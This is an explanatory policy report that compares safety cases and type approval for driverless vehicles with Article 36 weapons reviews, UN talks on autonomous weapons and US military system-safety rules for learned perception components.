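UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it. Under type approval, a manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle until an authority has approved its type.

| | UL 4600 | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Template for national rules | Binding where countries apply it |
| Who examines the safety case | An independent assessor, possibly in-house | Whoever national law designates | The approval authority |
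| Level of safety | The developer chooses | Competent and careful driver; no unreasonable risk | Same as the GTR |
| Position in December 2026 | In use since 2020 | Adopted | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |

The first authority's work is especially important because, under mutual recognition, other countries rely on it. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland's delegate asked during the drafting whether the provisions on authorities' competence also applied to authorities that only receive an approval. The UK's delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting it.

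The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects later. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that can't adopt a GTR has to notify the World Forum and give its reasons. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not turn the text into law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases. No federal rule currently requires Kodiak to get approval for the safety case for its highway trucks.

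UN approval applies to a type of vehicle, so a company that supplies the same driving system to several truck makers may face repeated assessments. In October 2026 the UK proposed looking at approving the driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the difficulties include dividing the requirements between the companies, information that one of them may withhold, and unclear legal responsibility. A driving system also depends on its vehicle much more than a tyre does, since a heavier truck running the same software will need more room to stop.

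The UN texts do not prescribe any particular technology, so an authority judges a neural network mainly by the vehicle's behaviour and the manufacturer's processes. Japan has begun a discussion of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Engineers will find it hard to give the root cause of a test collision if they can't tell whether such a system failed to see a pedestrian or saw one and made a bad decision. The Netherlands proposes auditing how companies manage data, training and model changes, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. That would be practical for companies that retrain often, but an update made under a good process can still make the model worse.

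### What the crash figures can support

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best-documented driverless fleet. In 2025 its researchers published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. They excluded freeways and adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drove most, since busy streets have more crashes. They counted crashes regardless of fault.

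Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse was 85% lower than the rate for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and crashes that injured cyclists were 82% less frequent. Waymo has since posted updates on its website that cover more miles.

These differences are large, and the choice of human drivers for comparison probably doesn't explain all of them. Waymo's own employees did the analysis, but US companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data. Differences in reporting are a more serious problem, because people often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even slight ones. The researchers adjusted the human injury figures for this, but the adjustment is an estimate.

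The study could not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The United States has roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the calculation used for SOTIF's validation targets, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and more if a death occurred.

The human benchmark is lower than the UN texts' standard of a competent and careful driver, because it includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo may well meet the higher standard too, but a comparison with the average driver doesn't prove it. The figures apply to Waymo's software on city streets, so they would be little help to a company that wants approval for a 36-tonne truck on an interstate.

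### When stopping is the hazard

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, published a description of its safety case and safety management system in 2022. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which added to her injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars and explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and responded by moving out of traffic.

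The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition (the UN texts call it a "mitigated risk condition"), the stable state, usually a safe stop, that an automated vehicle must reach when it can't continue. Pulling over is sensible after a light scrape, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it is about the worst thing the car can do with a person underneath. A safety case could correctly claim that the car always leaves the traffic lane after a side impact and still miss this hazard, if nobody has examined the assumption that the car correctly identifies the type of impact.

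Crash statistics would hardly show the problem either, because the collision counts as one crash with a serious injury whether or not the car moved afterwards. A safety performance indicator with a limit of zero for movement after contact with a person would reveal the problem the first time it happened. But somebody has to think of that indicator beforehand, and the car's sensors have to detect that the car has touched a person.

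A GTR rule that closely fits this case requires the vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs otherwise. The Alliance points out that in parts of the US it may take a long time for anyone to arrive. That is a fair concern when a truck is blocking a rural highway at night, but it does not justify moving before anyone has checked under the vehicle.

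For other situations, the UN rules are less specific. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on, which could be in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space. The safest place to stop depends on the traffic, what has gone wrong and, for a military vehicle, whether it is under fire.

### A document written to a conclusion

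UL 4600 requires the case for a system's safety to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Critics of safety cases worry about the word "compelling", because the company that writes the document wants to launch the vehicle and knows what the conclusion has to be. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who must show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. The worry has a precedent in the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case failed to prevent a fatal fire in 2006. Wagner and Carlan, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk".

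Defenders reply that the prompts in UL 4600 force engineers to consider hazards they might prefer to leave out, and that safety performance indicators can later show where the engineers were wrong. Both help, but in a company acting alone, the same people may decide which prompts apply and where to set the indicators' limits. Consumer Reports therefore wants any US scheme to include independent assessment, warning that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

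The Alliance doubts that outside review would solve this, because reviewers also rely on judgement. That is true, but an outside reviewer doesn't lose money if the launch is delayed, and under Regulation No. 185 the authority can choose tests that the manufacturer didn't. But the UK has found weaknesses in the text, including some requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Even a fully independent authority could overlook those requirements.

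Outside reviewers also need the facts. In 2024 Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the San Francisco crash that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The UN rules require vehicles to carry a tamper-protected data recorder so that authorities don't have to rely on the company's account. But in September 2026 the UK still listed as an open question what a vehicle must record and report after reaching its minimal risk condition. In the Cruise crash, the car dragged the pedestrian after it had first come to a stop.

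## How Article 36 weapons reviews treat learned components

Under UN Regulation No. 185, a company that wants to sell a driverless vehicle has to convince an authority with no financial stake in the sale that the vehicle is safe. The state that wants a weapon reviews it itself, often with lawyers from the ministry or service that is buying it, and no outside authority or other country has a say in the result. The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36, a single sentence in a 1977 treaty written decades before software could reliably recognize a person in a camera image.

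### The steps of a review

When a party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires it to determine whether "its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds it. Because the duty starts with study, lawyers can ask engineers to collect images of wounded and surrendering soldiers before anyone has trained a network. Making the same request after fielding would mean retraining the network.

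Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure. The guide from the ICRC, which is advice and not law, suggests one that comes down to four questions:

1. Is the item a weapon, means or method of warfare? The ICRC reads these words broadly, to include "less lethal" weapons and the tactics and operating procedures for using any weapon. Staff who are unsure should ask the reviewing lawyers.
2. Does a treaty or a customary rule forbid this kind of weapon? Poison and blinding lasers, for example, would fail here.
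3. Does the weapon break a general rule by its nature? It must not cause superfluous injury, and forces must be able to aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. If no existing rule covers the weapon, the reviewer considers "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".
4. What limits on use does it need? A weapon with a very wide blast might pass on condition that forces keep it away from towns.

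The second question usually doesn't rule out a learned component, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. But the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines bans munitions placed on or near the ground that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. If an army connected the truck's person detector to a roadside explosive charge, reviewers in the convention's member states would probably have to reject the device, however accurate the detector was.

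On the third question, the detector hardly affects superfluous injury, which depends mostly on the warhead. It matters a great deal for aiming in use C, where it nominates people as targets and its output helps determine where the warhead goes. Still, few weapons would fail this question. The ICRC's commentary gives the example of a weapon so imprecise that it would "inevitably" cause indiscriminate damage, and even a mediocre detector might be lawful to use somewhere, such as against warships on the open sea. Most of the difficult work therefore falls under the fourth question, where the reviewer has to specify where and under what conditions forces may use the weapon.

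### Who carries out reviews

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but only a small minority have a review procedure. The ICRC knew of only a limited number when it wrote its guide in 2006, and more states have set one up since. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that other parties can ask a state about its internal procedures for reviewing weapons. The reviews themselves usually stay secret, however.

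States that have described their weapons reviews conduct them in different ways. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre review weapons, and the centre published an outline of its procedure in 2016. Sweden has a standing delegation that includes lawyers, doctors and weapons engineers. This mix of expertise is useful for reviewing learned components, because few lawyers could judge without help whether a set of test images resembles a battlefield.

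The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The Defense Department has required legal reviews since 1974, before the Protocol existed, and lawyers in the service buying the weapon carry them out. The country has practical reasons to review weapons, because other treaties and customary law still bind it, and a ministry that skips the review may spend billions on something its forces can't lawfully use.

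The ICRC goes further and suggests that the duty to review arguably applies to every state, reasoning that all states must avoid unlawful weapons and a state that takes this seriously has to check. The point came up in Geneva in September 2026, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) was finishing three years of work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none, and called reviews "an emerging standard of international law".

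Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, disagreed. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that a state should review weapons only as its own obligations require, and that Türkiye did not accept the group's wording as settled customary law. The ICRC's argument works better as advice than as proof of a legal duty. A state that never checks its weapons is careless, but it breaks the rules on weapons only if one of them turns out to be unlawful.

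### Which of the three uses needs a review

In use A, the detector makes an unarmed supply truck brake for people. The truck isn't a weapon or, on an ordinary reading, a means of warfare, so most states would not review it under Article 36. Some lawyers extend "means of warfare" to equipment that helps forces attack, such as a targeting radar, but even they would have little reason to include a truck's brakes.

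Use B puts the same detector on a missile launcher. The whole vehicle is a weapon system, and the ICRC's guide calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. But a self-driving kit changes how the launcher moves and does not change the missile's guidance. If the launcher ran over a pedestrian on the way to its firing position, that would be an accident, not an attack, so the rules on distinction and proportionality would not directly apply. After checking that the fire-control system does not use the detector's output, a reviewer could reasonably spend little time on the detector.

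Use C clearly needs a review, even if an operator approves every target, because the detector helps select what the weapon attacks. Buying the detector off the shelf from a truck company wouldn't exempt an army from the review.

These answers are clear as long as each detector stays in its own vehicle. The UN experts may have complicated them in the report they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", which must be able to identify, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording is looser.

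Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station would not be part of the weapon. In a modern network, one sensor might find a target, a second confirm it and a launcher somewhere else attack it, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Read literally, the new wording could include any component capable of contributing. Sari concludes that equipment that is not itself a weapon or means of warfare might then need an Article 36 review, and that it is unclear whether states intended this.

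Suppose the army links the supply trucks in use A to a network, and their detectors start reporting the people they detect to a missile battery. The weights are the same and the trucks still brake for pedestrians, but a detection can now be the first step in an attack. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the new phrase means the same as the old one. But according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he also recorded that capability is what counts, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. That makes it hard to exclude the truck on the ground that its detector was built for braking.

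Sari's reading doesn't mean that every army truck needs a weapons review. Paragraph 25 is a working description for the UN talks and does not amend Article 36. A ministry could sensibly hold the review when it decides to connect the trucks to the battery, since their detections would then be used in targeting. But the ministry would need to know about the connection, and a software team might make it in an afternoon without buying anything.

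A use can also fall outside paragraph 25 and still need an Article 36 review. This is true of use C if an operator must approve each person the detector flags.

### What the lawyer needs from the engineer

To set limits on a weapon's use, a reviewer needs to know how it performs in the conditions where forces expect to use it. The ICRC asks for a full technical description, the intended types of target and the weapon's performance. For an artillery shell, a table of how far rounds land from the aiming point at each range provides much of the performance information. A learned detector's errors depend on clothing, light, posture and whatever else was rare in its training data, so the equivalent table would be far longer.

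Suppose the developers of use C test the detector on 300 civilians and it wrongly nominates none of them. If the trials are independent and representative, the developers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. But if they split the trials evenly among ten combinations of light and clothing, each combination has only 30 trials. For civilians in dark coats at dusk, for example, they can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 10%. The 1% figure is therefore not enough for a reviewer to approve the weapon for use at dusk.

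The reviewer also has to know roughly how many fighters and civilians will be where the weapon is used. A detector might correctly nominate 90% of enemy fighters as targets and wrongly nominate 1% of civilians. Along a trench with 100 fighters and two civilians, it would nominate about 90 fighters and almost never a civilian. In a town with ten fighters among 1,000 civilians, it would nominate about nine fighters and ten civilians. The network and its error rates are the same in both places, but a reviewer who might approve the weapon for the trench would have good reason to refuse it for the town.

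The label "fighter" is a problem even in the trench, because the law protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It explains the restriction with the example of a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but is protected again once they get off. Because the bus looks exactly the same in both cases, more training images of buses would not help a detector tell the difference.

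Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, test method or level of confidence. One state could approve a detector after 300 trials and another could insist on 30,000, and both could say they had complied. There is a reasonable case for leaving out a number, since the article has to cover bullets, lasers and software, and an error rate that is tolerable at sea may be unacceptable in a city. It is also disputed whether a number could express a judgement about distinction at all. Reviewers can still record which conditions the developers tested and how many trials support each conclusion. Without that record, a commander can't tell whether the approval covers a particular setting, such as a village at dusk.

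### Learning after approval

Reviewers examine a weapon as it is at the time of the review. If its network keeps learning, the weapon may later behave differently from the one they reviewed. Sometimes engineers collect data from the field, retrain the network at a base and install the new weights, much as carmakers do. A weapon could also adjust its own weights during a mission, which is harder to review.

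Sceptics of mission-time learning argue that a review can't cover behaviour the weapon hasn't yet learned. Reviewers have to determine whether the weapon's use would be unlawful, and they can't test that behaviour in advance. Weapons that start out identical may also diverge. If 100 drones leave the factory with the same network and each learns from what it sees, the army soon has 100 slightly different weapons, all covered by a single approval.

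Reviewers can assess the limits on what a weapon can learn. For example, designers might let a drone adapt to haze and low light but lock its list of target types, the area where it may attack and the score an object needs before the drone attacks it. Engineers could test the network at the extremes of the permitted adjustment, and the approval would cover everything in between.

How convincing this is depends on what the component does. A motor controller that learns to compensate for a bent propeller can change the motor's speed only within fixed bounds, which engineers can check. The sceptics have the stronger argument for target recognition, where the locks may not prevent a dangerous change. An adjustment for poor light could make the network more likely to mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle, even though the list of target types, the area and the required score stay the same. Tests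 at the extremes might not reveal this either, because a network can behave well at both ends of a range and badly in the middle.

Retraining at a base avoids most of these problems, because engineers can freeze each new version and test it before anyone uses it. People disagree about which versions need a new legal review. The ICRC sets no minimum size for modifications that need one. Taken literally, that means reviewing every update, which could leave forces using a worse version until the review is finished.

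States at the UN talks preferred a threshold for reviewing changes but disagreed about its wording. The December 2025 draft would have had states review changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the UK preferred the word "material" because legal reviewers know that standard better. An engineer could not tell from either word which measurements to compare.

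Suppose an update to the detector in use C reduces its errors on 10,000 test images from 400 to 300, but raises them from 4 to 20 on the 200 images that show farmers carrying tools. An engineer who looks only at the total would see an improvement and might not call the lawyers, for whom the fivefold increase among farmers would matter most. A threshold is therefore useful only if somebody has listed beforehand the groups and conditions to compare and set a limit for each.

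Reviewing a weapon after fielding can help, but armies have much poorer data than carmakers. A driverless truck returns with its recordings every evening. A one-way attack drone destroys its camera on impact, and if it sends no radio signals, there is no recording elsewhere. Even if the images survive, they may not show whether a person killed was a fighter, and the people who know may be on the other side of the front line. A company can ground its fleet when an indicator goes outside its limit, but a commander under attack may be unwilling to give up a weapon because of a suspicious trend. Any error that armies discover this way has probably already hurt someone, so later monitoring can't make up for inadequate testing before approval.

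### What changed in the UN text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) collected wording on which the group had provisionally agreed. States changed much of it before they adopted the report. The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September and explained the changes, which appear in a United Nations transcript. Delegations kept editing until the evening of 4 September, so the 3 September wording may differ from the adopted report.

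| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an autonomous weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" | Adopted: components "operating together" |
| Legal review | States "should" conduct reviews, in addition to their legal obligations | Paragraph 37, which used "must" in the text before states on 4 September |
| Modification | Review changes with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or effects | "Material" became the standard term on 3 September |
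| Testing | Test and evaluate, with realistic simulations, so that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | On 3 September, the aim became that people *can* understand them |
| Predictability | Users must be able to anticipate and control effects; no separate test for the technology | On 3 September, systems had to be predictable, reliable and traceable, with less weight on explainability |
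| Real-time learning | The system must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning | Paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters |

How much the change from "should" to "must" strengthens legal review depends on how states read "must". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a campaign statement from March, had called for the text to become a legally binding instrument. Türkiye, however, recorded its understanding that "must" only reflects obligations that a state already has. On that reading, the change adds no obligation for a state outside Additional Protocol I.

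On testing, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted "realistic" next to "simulations". Ukraine's delegate said a simulation has to reproduce the actual conditions of use. The UK wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might show how a weapon performs. Both positions are defensible, since a live trial can be better evidence than a simulation. A reviewer would still have to decide whether conditions in the trial, the simulation or both resemble those where forces will use the weapon.

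The wording on predictability was new since December and drew more objections. According to the ICRC, the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The United Arab Emirates and others asked what standard a weapon would have to meet, and Australia suggested adding "adequately". The UK noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It took "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct the data and decisions behind an AI system's output. After the revision of 3 September, Chile complained, according to a United Nations transcript, that explainability no longer ranked with the other three. The change may make little practical difference for a neural network, because engineers can often measure how reliably it recognises tanks but can seldom explain why it classified a particular shape as a tank.

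The provision on real-time learning still has a gap after the edits. Mission parameters include the area, the duration and the permitted types of target. A drone that adapts in flight could keep "tank" as its only permitted target but change which shapes it recognises as tanks. Whether that counts as changing the parameters is open to argument. Türkiye added an interpretation of paragraph 36(d) that allows a system to act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised. The safest interpretation would treat a change in what the network recognises as a change in the type of target, but states haven't agreed on this interpretation.

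The chair also deleted a paragraph relevant to what happens after a weapon fails review. The December version said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. Some states objected to "shall" as treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, so he removed the paragraph. Austria, Brazil and Chile were among those who regretted this. Article 36 only requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful. The ban on using an unlawful weapon comes from other rules, and those rules would not always stop a state from building the weapon or selling it abroad.

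Opinions of the result differ. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also regrets what the group left out, but considers the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

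### The November conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

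States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not decide whether it will be binding. The experts will continue drafting it until 2028 and recommend what legal force it should have, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The September provisions on testing, modification and predictability therefore create no new legal duties for now, and parties to Additional Protocol I still review weapons under the 1977 text of Article 36. Some governments may use the provisions anyway. The ICRC notes that certain states let their reviewers consider how the law is likely to develop, to avoid paying for weapons they would soon have to restrict or give up. Well before 2028, those reviewers could start asking developers for test results in each condition of use and a list of the changes that would reopen the review.

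## How armed forces assure the safety of autonomous systems

Armed forces had engineering rules for preventing accidents long before they had neural networks. This discipline, called system safety, consists of finding hazards, rating their risk and reducing it over a system's life. It is the nearest military counterpart to ISO 26262. Article 36 is a legal requirement, and weapons reviewers have to ask engineers for technical facts such as how a detector performs at dusk. Comparing the driving standards only with Article 36 would leave out most of what an army does to prevent its own vehicles from hitting people.

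### Rating hazards under MIL-STD-882E

US programmes follow the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 standard amended in 2023. Engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one for severity and probability. Severity runs from catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million) to negligible. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, with a separate level, "eliminated", for hazards that can no longer occur. A matrix converts the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk.

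Suppose engineers estimate that each driverless supply truck has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing somebody during its working life. Under the standard's suggested figures, this probability is "remote", a band that runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. A catastrophic hazard with a remote probability is rated a serious risk. An army with 5,000 such trucks should expect two or three deaths. A truck 400 times safer would fall in the same band and get the same rating, so the matrix is better for sorting hazards than for comparing two versions of a detector.

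The standard defines a hazard broadly enough to cover the subjects of both ISO 26262 and SOTIF, so a failed brake and a detector that misses a man in a dark coat belong in the same military analysis.

If a risk remains after the engineers have done what they can, an official must accept it before anyone is exposed. Programme managers can accept low and medium risks, the executive above them can accept serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official can accept high risks. For serious and high risks, a representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree. UL 4600 has no equivalent rule requiring more senior approval for greater risks. But the officials who accept the risks are also responsible for budgets and delivery dates, so they face some of the same pressure as a company that wants to launch.

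### How much control the software has

The probability of a software failure is hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how quickly brake pads wear out, but a program with a bug fails every time certain conditions occur, and only then. According to conference slides by Smith, engineers typically set the probability of a software failure to 1 in fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident.

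For software, MIL-STD-882E therefore combines severity with how much control the software has. This gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the level of rigour. Whitford defines the level of rigour as the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence in a software function. The table shows the results for hazards that could kill.

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Analysis, in addition to safety testing |
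|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nobody can step in in time | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
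| Influential | Gives an operator information for a decision | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| No safety impact | Has no influence on the hazard | 5 | None, and no safety testing either |

More autonomy generally means more work, much as it does under ISO 26262, but the two schemes treat human supervision differently. Under ISO 26262, an alert driver lowered the truck's braking fault from ASIL D to ASIL B. In the full military matrix, which Whitford reproduces, an independent safeguard changes the software's category from autonomous to semi-autonomous, but the index for a catastrophic hazard stays at 1.

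The extra work at the top of the scale is of limited use for a learned component, because index 1 mainly adds analysis of the code to what index 2 requires, and that analysis reveals little about a neural network. If a programme doesn't complete the tasks for index 1, it has to record the software's contribution as a high risk, then either pay for the missing work or ask the top acquisition official to accept the risk. This makes the gap explicit, but accepting the risk doesn't make the detector any better at finding people.

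The category also depends on a judgement about how carefully a person checks the software's output. In use C, where the truck's detector suggests people as targets, the software might count as influential if an operator studies every image before firing. An operator who has two seconds per target and approves nearly every suggestion is a much weaker check. A programme that called both arrangements "influential" would do the same limited analysis for both, even though the second depends more on the network.

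### The British safety case and the Nimrod

Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to produce a safety case, which it describes as "compelling, comprehensible and valid", a phrase that later appeared in UL 4600. The Ministry of Defence also expects risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing them until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

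Suppose an infrared camera would halve the supply truck's risk and cost £3,000 per truck. Equipping 5,000 trucks would cost £15 million and prevent one or two deaths, or about £12 million per death prevented. UK departments usually value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the ministry could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate, but it would have to make that argument and somebody could challenge it. Under the American matrix, the truck's rating wouldn't change, because a risk of 1 in 4,000 is still "remote".

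A safety case can also be badly wrong. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably leaked or overflowed onto a hot-air duct. A few years earlier, BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had prepared a safety case for the fleet that was meant to find hazards of this kind.

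Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over the work. The ministry's project team didn't notice, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE's reports. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the safety case treated a fuel leak as improbable, although the fleet had averaged about 40 leaks a year.

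Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, which turned the safety case into paperwork. He proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier for the people who operate the equipment to use. The Nimrod's faults were in pipes and ducts that an inspector could see and touch. A team that assumes its detector is safe because the trucks have driven for years would have an even harder time finding its faults.

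### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American programmes that put autonomy in weapons must also follow the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It makes MIL-STD-882E compulsory for these weapons and adds rules on testing and approval. It does not cover unarmed vehicles, so the supply truck in use A needs only ordinary system safety. The missile carrier in use B probably counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, because its crew chooses the targets even if software drives the vehicle. It would therefore have to go through the directive's tests but not its senior review.

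In use C, a weapon is also semi-autonomous if it only suggests people to attack and an operator decides on each attack. If it can select and attack people without further intervention, it is autonomous and needs senior review. The exemptions from that review include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other objects, but none covers an autonomous weapon that selects people to kill.

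Testing must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" and completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires tests of whether the AI is robust but sets no pass mark, leaving the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

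Senior US officials review the weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At each stage the officials check both the legal review and the engineering, so they can still reject a weapon that has passed its Article 36-style review.

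The directive's rules on change are fairly detailed:

- After initial operational testing, any further change must go through tests that check whether critical safety features still work.
- A new operating state, such as a mode in which the weapon attacks moving vehicles, needs additional tests if the Pentagon's independent test office calls for them.
- A new senior review is necessary if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

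These rules suit software whose operating states engineers can list. Retraining a detector could change which people it detects without changing any of those states (searching, tracking, attacking). The general test for degraded safety features should catch a dangerous change, but only if testers try the detector on the right people in the right conditions. "Substantially" is also no easier to measure than the "significant" and "material" changes that countries argued about in Geneva.

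The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour found in use. That makes sense when an enemy has discovered a weakness, but engineers who write an update overnight have little time to test it.

In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver within 30 days and to give the reasons and expected duration.

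### Is the directive still in force?

The 2023 text is probably still in force, though an update is overdue. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered one within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

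People disagree about what the revised directive should contain. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that selects targets and directs drones, which would bring more learned components under the directive's tests. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a rapid revision could leave less time for testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* connects them with growing unease about the Pentagon's changes to its AI policies.

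A rule in force doesn't guarantee compliance either. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on Pentagon AI projects, some of them for target recognition. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged the projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The directive requires weapons to comply with the department's AI principles, so a programme that neglects those principles could also breach the directive, though the officials' acknowledgement doesn't prove that any weapon skipped the directive's tests.

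### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge their weapons trials. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

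The office kept its legal duties after the cuts, and the services still have to test their systems. Under Directive 3000.09, the office must oversee standards for realistic trials, approve test plans for the largest programmes, decide when changed software needs more tests and set standards for collecting data after fielding. It now has about half as many people to do this, and no contractors, while learned components are creating more changes to examine. Some of the work may have been duplicated, as Hegseth says, but a second team is particularly useful for learned components because developers tend to test the conditions they thought of when they collected the training data.

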